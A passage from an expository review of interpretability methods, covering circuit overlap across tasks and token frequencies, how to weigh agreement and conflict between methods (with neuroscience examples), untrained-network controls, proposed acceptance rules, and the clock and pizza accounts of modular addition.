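The small gap for coarse circuits doesn't show that the tasks share a mechanism. If addition uses one group of neurons in an MLP and the science questions use another, removing the whole MLP harms performance on both. Li and Subramani point out that earlier studies took shared heads as a sign that two tasks share an algorithm. The coarse circuits in Li and Subramani's study overlapped even for addition and science questions, which makes that inference doubtful.

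Some of the overlap is nearly inevitable. Gemma 2 2B has 234 heads and MLPs, so the circuit for one example contains about 24 of them. Nearly all of the components EAP-IG selected were MLPs, of which the model has only 26. Any two sets of 24 MLPs out of 26 share at least 22. Too few MLPs also remain outside the circuit for a properly matched random set, so necessity is hard to interpret in the Gemma models. But the specificity gap was also near zero in the two Llama models and only 2.7 points in Qwen3, where the circuits contained more heads than MLPs.

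In one of the Llama models, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 parts, of which 14 were MLPs and three were attention heads. One of these heads attended mostly to the marker at the start of the text. Another attended to whatever the task was about, such as the digits in addition and the names in indirect object identification. A head like that could do the same general job in every task.

Neuron reuse may also be low because the model solves each example differently, or because it follows the same steps with different contents. An additional experiment with sparse features in Gemma 2 2B supports the second explanation for indirect object identification. Removing the 256 features that most examples shared left accuracy at 100%, but removing each example's own top features greatly lowered the probability of the correct name. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent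 the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary between examples. The circuits for "Ann" and "Maria" could then differ in many features even if the model chooses both names by the same rule.

The neuron circuits leave out attention, so they are not simply a more detailed version of the coarse circuits. Two tasks could use separate neurons and still depend on the same attention heads.

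### Different methods, different circuits

Li and Subramani repeated everything with RelP, the method that treats nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers. The contrast between coarse and fine circuits remained, with specificity gaps of 5.4 points for heads and MLPs and 26.8 for neurons. But the circuits themselves were quite different. To compare them, the researchers used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of parts in both circuits by the number in either:

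$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

At the coarse level, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.23, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56. Changing the method therefore altered the circuit more than changing the task did. Someone who compared an EAP-IG circuit for addition with a RelP circuit for science questions could easily mistake a difference between the methods for one between the tasks.

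The methods may disagree partly because they approximate different interventions. As Li and Subramani applied them, EAP-IG estimates the effect of putting corrupted activations into a clean run, and RelP estimates the effect of putting clean activations into a corrupted run. These are the tests for necessity and sufficiency, respectively, which can pick out different heads when a model has a backup. The overlap of 0.23 is still well above the value of about 0.05 expected for two random selections of a tenth of the parts.

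### One task, several circuits

Circuits can also differ when the task and the search method stay the same. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for a circuit for indirect object identification, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges (the connections that carry one part's output to another). Both circuits chose the right name every time with all other edges set to zero. They had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, an overlap of 4.1%.

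Chen and colleagues conclude that the model has several distinct mechanisms for the task, but one of their results complicates this. When they deleted only the first circuit, accuracy fell to about 46%, no better than guessing between the two names, even though 1,193 edges of the second circuit were still in place. Perhaps the 96 shared edges are essential, or perhaps the rest of the model, which was left in place, interferes with the second circuit. In either case, the two circuits aren't independent backups, and their low overlap doesn't establish that they work differently.

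Most searches would miss the second circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that these searches average their scores over all examples of a task and return one circuit, without checking whether the model processes the examples in the same way.

### Do rare tokens have their own mechanism?

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) examined a case where circuits seemed to differ for a meaningful reason. The model had to continue a repeated sequence of tokens by copying, as induction heads do. The rule is the same for every token, but models tend to copy rare tokens less reliably, so a model might have a separate mechanism for them. The rival explanation is that the model has one mechanism and the circuit search finds different versions of it.

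The researchers sorted tokens into four bands by how often they occur in the training data, and matched the bands for word length. A fifth condition mixed the bands in their natural proportions. They searched for circuits in five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using ACDC, which replaces the signal on each edge with the signal from a corrupted prompt and drops the edge if the model's output barely changes. They ran three searches per condition in each model, each with a fresh sample of tokens, which gave 75 circuits.

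The first comparison was structural. In every model, circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, by 0.013 to 0.032 on the Jaccard index. In the four larger models, the circuits for rare tokens were also bigger. These differences are statistically reliable, but repeating the search makes them look much less important. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.37 for circuits from different bands and 0.39 for circuits from the same band, so the low overlap between bands may not indicate separate mechanisms.

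For the second comparison, Bayat Makou and colleagues tested each circuit on the other conditions. In the four larger models, circuits averaged 88% to 96% accuracy on the condition they came from and 86% to 95% on the others. One result looked like specialisation in the largest model, where circuits for rarer tokens were 92.1% accurate on common ones, but circuits for common tokens were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. They attribute this asymmetry to circuit size, since a bigger circuit contains more of what is needed to process any input. When they repeated the structural and transfer comparisons on subject–verb agreement, the circuits for rare words were not consistently bigger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. Their explanation therefore seems reasonable, although copying rare tokens may still require more of the shared machinery.

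They also began with a core of edges that all five conditions shared, then added the edges specific to one condition:

$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{average gain in accuracy on the other conditions}}{\text{gain on the condition the edges came from}}.$$

Specialised edges should give an efficiency well below 100%. In the largest model the gains were 73.3 and 75.6 points, an efficiency of 97%, and the lowest efficiency in any model was 81%. But this test may be less strict than it sounds, because the added edges may have included some that several conditions shared, which we would expect to transfer. The paper defines the added edges as those found in only one condition, and it reports that such edges do almost nothing to close the gap between the core and the full circuit. Yet the gain from the added edges matches that entire gap in every model. The accuracy of whole circuits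 on other conditions is easier to interpret.

The added edges still helped slightly more on the condition they came from, by 1.6 to 2.9 points. Bayat Makou and colleagues suspect that this advantage comes from using corrupted activations as replacements, because it disappeared when they used zeros. But with zeros, the added edges improved accuracy by less than half a point on any condition in the three largest models, so there was hardly any gain left to compare. With average activations, the advantage in those models was about 5 to 7 points but not statistically significant. The edges may therefore still be slightly specialised.

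The third comparison took the residual stream at the last token of a prompt from one band and put it into a run on a prompt from another. In the four larger models, the output followed the prompt that supplied the state at least 94% of the time, and swaps within a band worked no better than swaps between bands. However, these figures come from the layer where swapping worked best, which was the last layer in two of the models and close to the last in the other two. By then the model has probably found the token to copy. The swap therefore shows that the model represents its nearly finished answer the same way for rare and common tokens, but not that it found the answer the same way.

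### Testing edges or whole components

Edge-level evaluation tests a circuit by preserving only the edges in it. Source-level evaluation preserves every edge that leaves a component if at least one of that component's edges is in the circuit.

Suppose component A sends a signal to B and C, and each passes what it receives to the output. The signal is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the model answers correctly only if the output receives a total of 2. A search finds three of the four edges but misses the one from A to C.

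| Edge | In the circuit? | Signal in edge-level evaluation | Signal in source-level evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| A to C | No | 0 | 1 |
| B to output | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| C to output | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| Total at output | | 1, wrong answer | 2, right answer |

Source-level evaluation restores the missing edge because A already has another edge in the circuit. The circuit's score then includes the effect of a connection that the search did not find.

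In the largest Pythia model, the core of edges shared by all five conditions had an accuracy of about 12% when evaluated at edge level, and 85 percentage points more at source level. The difference was 22 points in the smallest model. The core is deliberately incomplete, so these figures don't mean that source-level evaluation generally inflates the accuracy of published circuits by that much. But they show that it can make a circuit seem nearly complete when most of the necessary connections are missing. Even at edge level, the edges shared by at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between the core and the full circuit in all but the smallest model.

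### Checking that the tests can detect a difference

Finding no specialisation is informative only if the tests could have detected it. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on the cue at the start of the prompt, the model had to either copy a token from earlier in the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table.

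Seven of the models learned both rules. In six of these, removing attention heads harmed copying but not the table, while removing MLPs harmed the table but not copying. This double dissociation confirmed that the two rules depended on different parts of the model. The researchers then ran the same circuit search and transfer test on these six models.

| | Frequency bands in Pythia | Two rules in small transformers |
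|---|---|---|
| Overlap within a condition | 0.39 to 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Overlap between conditions | 0.37 to 0.76 | 0.21 |
| Transfer efficiency | 81% to 97% | −6% |

The tests clearly detected the two mechanisms. The efficiency was negative because edges for one rule slightly reduced accuracy on the other. Rare and common tokens are therefore unlikely to take routes as different as these. The result is weaker evidence about subtler differences, because one rule depended on heads and the other on MLPs, and a search that treats each head and MLP as a unit can easily separate the two.

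Searching the Pythia models with EAP-IG gave further support. The EAP-IG circuits overlapped with the ACDC circuits by only 0.28 to 0.60, but they also showed no consistent advantage on their own band. This check is weaker for the largest model, where EAP-IG needed about five times as many edges to reach even 60% accuracy.

Bayat Makou and colleagues found one effect of frequency that was not due to the search. The model's provisional prediction, read after each layer, settled 78% to 90% of the way through the model for rare tokens and 61% to 72% for common ones. They don't know why. The same mechanism may need more layers to reach a clear answer, or the later layers may do something extra for rare tokens.

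### Whether the two studies agree

The two studies draw compatible conclusions. Li and Subramani show that tasks can share heads and MLPs without sharing a mechanism, and Bayat Makou and colleagues show that circuits with different edges can use the same one. Both studies tested how circuits affected performance as well as how much they overlapped. Removing neuron circuits harmed their own task much more than other tasks, so the differences between those circuits affected the model's behavior. The copying circuits worked nearly as well on other frequency bands, so most of the differences between them had little effect.

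The studies also varied different things. Li and Subramani compared different tasks, while Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the task fixed and changed how common the tokens were. A model could use separate neurons for addition and science questions and still use one mechanism to copy both rare and common tokens.

The main uncertainty is what happens inside the components, because Bayat Makou and colleagues did not test whether features within a head or MLP specialise. If rare and common tokens used different neurons in the same MLP, a transferred circuit would include both groups of neurons, and the transfer test would show no difference. They also kept or removed each edge at all token positions together, so the search could not detect two bands using the same edge at different positions. In a separate check, the importance of shared edges was distributed over positions slightly differently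 between bands. The evidence against separate mechanisms therefore applies to the connections between whole components.

A search for neuron circuits would probably find some differences between rare and common tokens, since Li and Subramani found that even examples of the same task share few neurons. Those differences would be evidence of specialisation only if they were larger than the differences between two samples from the same frequency band. Removing the neurons found on rare tokens would also have to impair copying of new rare tokens more than copying of common ones.

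## Weighing agreement and disagreement between methods

Two methods that agree seem to support a claim better than one, but how much better depends on why they agree. Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate this. For explanations A and B and a result $D$,

$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid B)}.$$

In words, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by how much more probable the result is under A than under B.

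Suppose explanations A and B are equally likely at first, and each method has an 80% chance of giving a positive result if A is true and a 20% chance if B is true. One positive result multiplies the odds in favor of A by 4, which raises the probability of A to 80%. If the methods err independently, a second positive result multiplies the odds by 4 again, to 16 to 1, and the probability of A rises to about 94%.

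Now suppose that every positive under B comes from one shared artefact, such as a badly chosen set of prompts that both methods use. Under B, both methods are then positive with probability 0.2, and otherwise both are negative. Under A, they still detect the effect independently, so both are positive with probability $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$. After two positives, the odds in favour of A are 0.64 to 0.2, which gives A a probability of only 76%.

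The second positive lowers confidence in A from 80% to 76%. After the first positive, B can be true only if the artefact is present, and in that case a second positive is certain. If A is true, a second positive has a probability of only 0.8, so observing one multiplies the odds of A against B by 0.8.

| Results | Probability of A, independent errors | Probability of A, shared artefact |
|---|---|---|
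| One positive | 80% | 80% |
| Two positives | 94% | 76% |
| One positive, one negative | 50% | 100% |
| Two negatives | 6% | 5% |

In the last column, a mixed result proves A because this artefact always affects both methods. Real artefacts don't always affect both, but a disagreement can still be good evidence that an earlier positive was not caused by an artefact.

Researchers usually don't know whether their methods share an artefact. If they put the chance at 50%, two positive results give A a probability of 84%. The second positive raises confidence in A as long as that chance is below 75%. If A is true, the methods may also tend to detect or miss the effect together. If they always give the same result, the second adds nothing and A stays at 80%.

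### What a further method has to exclude

It's hard to check whether errors are independent. Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, instead argues that a further method helps when it excludes a rival explanation that the earlier ones left open. In the research on imagined stripes, for example, the magnetic pulses excluded the by-product explanation, which a second type of scanner could not have done.

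The same reasoning can help us choose which tests to run on a network. Suppose a probe can predict from a layer's activations whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural.

| Explanation | Probe on familiar nouns | Probe on new nouns | Patching the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model uses the information | Works | Works | Changes the verb |
| The layer holds it, but nothing reads it | Works | Works | No effect |
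| The probe memorised which nouns are plural | Works | Fails | No effect |

A more powerful probe tested on the same nouns would not rule out any of these explanations. If patching changes the verb, that rules out the two explanations in which the model doesn't use what the probe found. If patching has no effect, the researcher needs the new nouns to distinguish between those two.

Schupbach's criterion works only for rival explanations that somebody has thought of. A researcher who never suspects the artefact in the Bayesian example will calculate 94% when the right answer is 76%.

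Psychologists have a check that can reveal a shared artefact even when nobody has identified it. Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed measuring several traits with several methods and comparing all the correlations, in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. Here is a made-up example with two traits, each measured by a questionnaire and by friends' ratings.

| | Sociability, questionnaire | Anxiety, questionnaire | Sociability, friends |
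|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety, questionnaire | 0.5 | | |
| Sociability, friends | 0.6 | 0.1 | |
| Anxiety, friends | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The two measures of sociability correlate at 0.6, as do the two measures of anxiety. These correlations should be high, and higher than those between different traits measured in the same way, which here are 0.5 and 0.4. If the 0.6 correlations were only 0.3, the two methods would still agree to some extent, but a person's scores would depend more on the method than on the trait. The traits themselves seem nearly unrelated, because they correlate at only 0.1 when measured by different methods. Most of the 0.5 correlation between the questionnaire scores therefore probably comes from something about questionnaires, such as a tendency to agree with every statement.

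A matrix like this can also compare circuits, using tasks instead of traits and overlap instead of correlation. Li and Subramani's coarse circuits would fail the test because changing the method altered them more than changing the task did.

### When methods conflict

Stegenga (2009) objected in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance* that methods often conflict, and that scientists have no agreed rule for combining conflicting results. Bayes' rule can combine them only given the probability of each combination of results under each rival explanation. In the example, one positive and one negative result made A either 50% probable or certain, depending only on how the errors were related. Two researchers who disagree about that relation can therefore draw different conclusions from the same results, even if both do the arithmetic correctly.

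Counting how many methods support each explanation assumes that the methods are equally reliable and that their errors are independent. When MEG results on face orientation in the prefrontal cortex conflicted with those of two other methods, the reason to doubt the MEG results was not the count but the fact that MEG signals can leak between areas.

Stegenga's objection is convincing if researchers want to draw a single conclusion from conflicting results immediately. But they can also investigate why the results conflict, as neuroscientists did when brain scans and electrodes produced different results about V1.

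### Scans and spikes in V1

In binocular rivalry, each eye sees a different image, and people usually perceive one image at a time, switching every few seconds. Since the images stay the same, brain activity that follows the switches must reflect something in the observer. *Spikes, BOLD, Attention, and Awareness* (Boynton, 2011) reviews the evidence on whether V1 contains such activity. In human fMRI studies, the V1 signal strongly followed what people perceived, sometimes as strongly as when the experimenters actually switched the images. In monkeys, only about 20% of the neurons in early visual areas followed perception, compared with about 90% in parts of the temporal lobe.

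These studies differed in species as well as method, so Maier, Wilke and colleagues (2008), in *Divergence of fMRI and neural signals in V1 during perceptual suppression*, took both kinds of measurement in the same two monkeys. The monkeys saw a target with one eye, and surrounding dots could then make them stop seeing it while it was still on the screen. For comparison, the researchers also showed a stimulus on the screen and then removed it.

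Besides spikes, they recorded the local field potential (LFP), the voltage that an electrode picks up from the surrounding tissue. Spikes are a neuron's output, while the LFP is thought to reflect mainly activity at the synapses, where neurons receive their input. Boynton gives the frequency ranges.

| Signal in V1 | A stimulus really appears or disappears | The target vanishes only from perception |
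|---|---|---|
| Blood oxygen (fMRI) | Changes | Falls |
| LFP, 5–30 cycles per second | Changes | Falls |
| LFP, 30–90 cycles per second | Changes | No change |
| Spikes | Changes | No change |

If the difference between species had caused the conflict, the scans and spikes should have agreed when both were recorded in the same monkeys, but they did not. If the electrodes had been faulty or in the wrong place, the signals should also have disagreed when a real stimulus appeared, but they agreed well in that case. The remaining explanation is that the scanner and the electrodes measure different kinds of activity, which normally change together but diverge during suppression.

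The electrode recordings support this explanation even without the scans. Wilke, Logothetis and Leopold, in *Local field potential reflects perceptual suppression in monkey visual cortex*, found that slow changes in the LFP were related to whether a monkey saw the target, but spikes in V1 were not. *Contextual Modulation of Feedforward Inputs to Primary Visual Cortex* argues that the need to report a percept is unlikely to explain the conflict either, because effects on V1 neurons are about as large whether or not monkeys report what they see.

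*Does V1 response suppression initiate binocular rivalry?* (Carlson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) describes how the scan and the spike count could differ. Higher visual areas send feedback to V1, which may alter synaptic activity without much changing how often V1 neurons fire. The scan would detect this feedback, but a spike count would not. In that case both methods were right, because V1's input changes with perception while its firing rate hardly does. Counting the results as one vote for and one against would have missed this.

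### Why the scans had seemed trustworthy

Researchers had good reasons to treat the fMRI signal as a measure of neural firing. Boynton describes several tests in which it matched predictions from monkey recordings. In one test, the two methods at first seemed to disagree, because the human fMRI signal keeps rising as image contrast increases, while the response of a typical V1 neuron levels off. Researchers resolved the conflict by estimating the average response of the whole population, which also keeps rising because some neurons do not level off.

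But these tests all changed the stimulus, so they could not establish that the scan would still follow firing when only perception or attention changed. Similarly, a substitute model of a network, such as the transcoder in Olah's example, may match the network under the conditions tested but not under others.

### What remains unexplained

Boynton considers other explanations of the conflict, such as timing. Feedback takes a while to reach V1, and electrode studies often measure only the early response. This explanation fits some findings on attention, but in Maier and colleagues' experiment the spikes didn't fall during the suppression.

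Another explanation is that fMRI is more sensitive because it averages over many neurons. Suppose attention raises a neuron's rate from 20 to 21 spikes per second. The variance of the rate is about 1.5 times its mean, or 30, so the standard deviation is about 5.5 and the effect is 0.18 standard deviations. Boynton estimates that an experimenter would need 450 to 500 trials or neurons for an 80% chance of detecting it. A voxel 3 mm across contains about a quarter of a million neurons, and he calculates that averaging over them reduces the noise to a negligible 0.014 spikes per second.

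That figure seems much too low. Boynton assumes a covariance of 0.2 between neurons, which probably means a correlation of 0.2, and averaging can't remove noise that the neurons share. For $n$ neurons, the standard deviation of the average is

$$\sqrt{30\left(\frac{1-0.2}{n} + 0.2\right)},$$

which stays above 2.4 spikes per second however large $n$ is. The effect is then about 0.4 standard deviations, which takes about a fifth as many trials to detect as in a single neuron. Averaging does help, but not nearly enough to make the noise disappear. It also doesn't explain why the faster part of the LFP, which comes from many neurons too, did not change during suppression.

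It is also unclear which part of the LFP the fMRI signal follows. *Stimulus-induced dissociation of neuronal firing rates and local field potential gamma power* reports that plaid patterns made V1 neurons in macaques fire more than simple stripes did, but reduced LFP power in the gamma band. The fMRI signal followed gamma power rather than spiking. This confirms that the fMRI signal can fail to track spiking even when nothing disappears from perception. In Maier and colleagues' experiment, however, gamma power did not change while the fMRI signal fell. Boynton also mentions a study in which attention reduced gamma power in monkey V1, whereas researchers have never found that attention reduces the fMRI signal. No single frequency band seems to predict the fMRI signal in all these cases.

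Carlson and colleagues say the cause of the divergence is still unclear. Electrodes may sample some types of neuron more than others, while the blood supply may respond most to types that the electrodes miss. Neurons could also change how closely they synchronise without changing how often they fire, and a spike count would not reveal this.

Bahmani, Murayama and colleagues (2014), in *Binocular Flash Suppression in the Primary Visual Cortex*, found that suppression does have a small but significant effect on V1 firing, in both awake and anaesthetised monkeys. Its presence under anaesthesia suggests that at least part of the effect doesn't depend on an awake animal's perception.

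The meaning of the fMRI change is uncertain too. *Perception is associated with the brain's metabolic response to sensory stimulation* cites evidence that attention, rather than perception, changes the signal in human V1, although some experiments that suppressed a stimulus found an effect of perception. People probably pay less attention to something they can't see, so an experiment has to vary attention and visibility separately to tell which one changes the signal.

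### What overlap proves

Researchers may also accept the same results but disagree about what they show. In *Language and/or memory*, Piai, Madan and Francken (2025) describe a symposium about whether language and memory are separate abilities, focusing on word retrieval and recall of events. They informally surveyed the audience on whether overlapping brain activity is a good criterion for treating the two as one domain, and whether damage that impairs both is. Opinions were divided, but most respondents said no to each question. Only some of the 89 participants answered every question, and Piai and colleagues warn against reading too much into the survey. Still, the result is surprising because the field relies heavily on both kinds of evidence.

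Piai and colleagues describe evidence from several methods that language and memory are linked. Three people with severe amnesia after damage to the hippocampus were worse at naming pictures than ten healthy people. A meta-analysis found poorer memory in people with a progressive language disorder, even for nonverbal material. An automated analysis of many fMRI studies found a correlation of 0.37 between the brain maps for language and memory. Electrical recordings showed similar changes in brain rhythms when people retrieved words and when they recognised something they had seen before.

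Piai and colleagues had concluded from the similar rhythms that the brain uses the same machinery for language and memory. In the same paper, they decide that this doesn't follow. We would also expect similar rhythms if language were part of memory, if it depended on memory, or if each influenced the other. The other findings don't settle the matter either, and some patients have lost one ability but kept the other.

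Two tasks may also activate the same brain region in a scan but produce different electrical activity there. Whether they share a mechanism then depends on how much detail the researcher thinks is relevant, and the researcher can't settle that by collecting more data.

Researchers could improve on this by following Campbell and Fiske's matrix and adding a task that should depend little on either ability, such as judging which of two tones is higher. If that task produced the same rhythms, the similarity between words and events would be weak evidence of a special link between language and memory. If it did not, the case for some link would be stronger, but the researchers would still have to state which kind of link they meant and find a result that distinguishes it from the others.

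### Untrained networks as controls

A positive result is weak evidence for a mechanism if the method would have given the same result without it. Researchers can check this in an artificial network by running the method on a copy with random weights. The copy has learned nothing, so any learned mechanism the method seems to find there is a false positive.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a well-known demonstration of a similar error, in which researchers put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. A standard analysis found active voxels in the fish because it tested many voxels without correcting for the number of tests. With 8,000 voxels and a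 false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, about eight will seem active by chance.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports that automated measures rated features from random transformers about as interpretable as those from trained ones. One reason may be that text already has structure before a network processes it. A random network usually responds differently to "Paris" than to other words, so an autoencoder can find a feature for "Paris" and a language model can label it correctly, even though training didn't create the feature. Sutter and colleagues' nonlinear maps failed the same kind of control when they found an algorithm in untrained models.

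Testing two methods on the same untrained networks can also reveal shared artefacts that testing each method separately would miss. Suppose each method gives a positive result on 20% of these networks. If their errors are independent, both should be positive on about 4%. If both are positive on nearly 20%, their errors mostly coincide, and their agreement on a trained network deserves much less weight.

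The control has limits because an untrained network also can't do the task. If a result passes the control, it probably doesn't come only from the input and the architecture, but researchers still have to intervene to find out whether the trained model uses the feature. They also have to intervene if the result fails, because a trained model may well rely on information that even random weights preserve.

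### Rules for accepting a mechanism

Some researchers have proposed general rules for deciding when a claim about a mechanism deserves acceptance. Long (2025), in *Triangulation as an Acceptance Rule for Multilingual Mechanistic Interpretability*, would test a circuit in several languages. One example is a circuit that controls whether a French translation uses masculine, feminine or gender-inclusive forms. The rule has three requirements:

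- **Necessity:** removing the circuit makes the behaviour worse.
- **Sufficiency:** patching in the circuit's activations from a sentence that calls for a different gender changes the translation accordingly.
- **Invariance:** these effects hold whether the original sentence is in English, German or Spanish. Patching between sentences with the same meaning has little effect, and so does patching parts that only detect the language.

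The score is the share of these interventions that turn out as predicted. A circuit passes if its score is above a threshold overall and in each language. Researchers would set the threshold by scoring placebo circuits, such as random ones, and choosing a value that few of these placebos reach.

Long calls this triangulation, but every test intervenes on activations, so a single flaw could affect them all. For example, patches may push the model into states that never occur naturally. Long reduces this risk by limiting how far patched activations may depart from normal ones. But patching between languages also requires a learned map from one language's activations to another's, and a map that is too flexible can produce a false match. Lawlor and colleagues require methods to have unrelated sources of bias, so by their standard, agreement between these tests is fairly weak evidence.

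Averaging over different kinds of test also weakens the score. Suppose researchers use four kinds equally often: removal, patching a different gender, patching the same meaning, and patching the language detectors. A circuit that fails every sufficiency test but passes all the others scores 75%, so it would pass a 70% threshold. A separate minimum for each kind of test would prevent this. Long acknowledges that several redundant circuits could pass. The paper describes an experimental plan and the expected outcomes but reports no results.

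Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, draw on the philosophy of science to list explanatory virtues, which are qualities that make an explanation more likely to be true. One of them, co-explanation, measures how well an explanation $E$ accounts for results together, beyond how well it accounts for each one alone:

$$\log\frac{P(x_1, \ldots, x_n \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i \mid E)}.$$

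In the Bayesian example, the two positive results are independent under A, so the ratio is $0.64/(0.8 \times 0.8) = 1$ and the score is 0. Under B with the shared artefact, the ratio is $0.2/(0.2 \times 0.2) = 5$ and the score is about 1.6 (using natural logarithms). B does better on this virtue because the artefact explains why the two results occur together. But A still makes the pair more probable, 0.64 against 0.2, so a single virtue can favour the less probable explanation.

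Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the most important virtues for choosing between explanations are simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary. A fruitful explanation predicts data that nobody had when it was proposed. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change would improve its fit by enough to justify the added complexity. This last criterion counts against a theory whose supporters change a prediction after seeing the result.

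Ayonrinde and Jaburi used their framework to compare four approaches to interpretability. They found that compact proofs, which use an explanation to prove a guarantee about a model's performance, take account of many of the virtues. The comparison did not test whether explanations with these virtues are more often correct.

In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud proposes a procedure called Predict-Intervene-Validate. Researchers first register a prediction and test it on new models. They then intervene on the mechanism while controlling for other effects. Finally, they check whether the claim still holds under different conditions without adjusting any settings.

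Bugaud tried this on Elman networks, an early and simple kind of recurrent network, using a claim about dimensions of their internal state that do not vary with the input. On 300 new networks, the prediction was right in 97.8% of the cases it flagged, and it flagged 92.0% of those it should have. Altering the weights broke the proposed mechanism in all 393 attempts, and the claim held in all 160 tests at 12.5 times the original scale. The procedure also rejected 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses.

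| Proposal | Evidence it uses | What has been tested |
|---|---|---|
| Long | Interventions on activations, in several languages | Nothing yet |
| Ayonrinde and Jaburi | Any data, judged by a list of virtues | Applied to four approaches, but not checked against known mechanisms |
| Bugaud | Predictions, interventions and transfer to new conditions | One mechanism in simple recurrent networks, by the procedure's author |

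Predict-Intervene-Validate therefore has the most evidence behind it, and it combines more kinds of test than Long's rule. But it concerns claims about populations of models, and hundreds of small networks are much easier to train than hundreds of large language models. The rejected hypotheses are also hard to interpret unless we know which were false.

A more direct test would use networks whose mechanisms are already known, such as the small transformers that Bayat Makou and colleagues trained on two rules. Researchers could give each procedure a mixture of true and false claims about these networks and measure what fraction of each it accepts. Those fractions would replace the values of 0.8 and 0.2 assumed in the Bayesian example, at least for networks of that kind.

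## Disputes over how networks do arithmetic

Arithmetic is a good subject for comparing explanations because researchers know the right answers and can often run a small network on every possible input. They have still disagreed about how networks add. Much of the disagreement is about modular addition, in which only the remainder counts, as on a clock, where three hours after 10 is 1.

### The clock

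Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add modulo 113. They gave it 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorised those pairs but needed about 10,000 passes through them before it could add the other pairs. This late jump in performance is called grokking.

They proposed that the finished network places each number $a$ on a circle, at the point $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$. Here $w$ is $2\pi k/113$, and the whole number $k$ is the frequency. The network then adds the angles of the two numbers with the identity

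$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

and the matching one for sines. Each possible answer $c$ gets the score $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is highest when $c$ is right. The network did this at five frequencies and added the scores.

Nanda and colleagues supported this with several kinds of evidence. The activations rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers changed. The weights that turn MLP neuron activations into scores consisted almost entirely of waves at the five frequencies. A sum of five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the scores. Removing the five frequencies reduced accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved performance.

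This is a strong combination of evidence from activations, weights and interventions. But most of these tests show which waves the network uses, so a different method built from the same waves could also pass them.

### The pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) described such a method. They trained networks to add two numbers, $a$ and $b$, modulo 59. Some networks had ordinary attention, and others had constant attention, which gives both numbers the same fixed weight. Both kinds often placed the numbers on circles. But the clock method has to multiply values that depend on $a$ by values that depend on $b$, and a network with constant attention can't use attention to do this.

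It can take the average of the two points instead:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(E_a + E_b) = \cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right),$$

where $E_a$ and $E_b$ are the points for $a$ and $b$. All pairs with the same sum have their averages on one line through the centre of the circle, so the network can find the sum from the line's direction. It needs only absolute values for this, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$, and ReLU neurons can easily compute absolute values. The lines divide the disc into slices, which is why Zhong and colleagues called the method the pizza.

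Its weakness is that numbers on opposite sides of the circle have an average near the centre, where the slices meet. For one frequency, the two methods give answer $c$ these scores:

$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos(w(a+b-c)), \qquad Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The table shows three sums that equal 2 modulo 5, with $w = 2\pi/5$.

| Sum | Clock, right answer | Clock, best wrong answer | Pizza, right answer | Pizza, best wrong answer |
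|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 |
| 3 + 4 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 0 + 2 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.10 |

The clock and pizza methods both choose the right answer every time, so we can't tell them apart by accuracy. But with the pizza method, the right answer's lead over the best wrong answer falls from 0.69 for 1 + 1 to 0.21 for 0 + 2, while with the clock method the lead stays the same.

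Zhong and colleagues built three tests on differences like this. The first, distance irrelevance, groups input pairs by $a-b$ and divides the average spread of the right answers' scores within a group by their spread over all pairs. An exact pizza would get 0, because its score for the right answer depends only on $a-b$. The second, gradient symmetricity, measures whether a small change to the embedding of $a$ affects the output in the same way as the same change to the embedding of $b$. It should for the pizza, which uses only the average of the two embeddings, but generally not for the clock. The third keeps only some of the circles in the embeddings and measures the accuracy that remains.

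| Test | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Accuracy with three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

With only one circle, the constant-attention network was 32.8% accurate and failed completely at certain values of $a-b$, as the pizza explanation predicts. The pizza formula then explained about 99% of the variance in the network's scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

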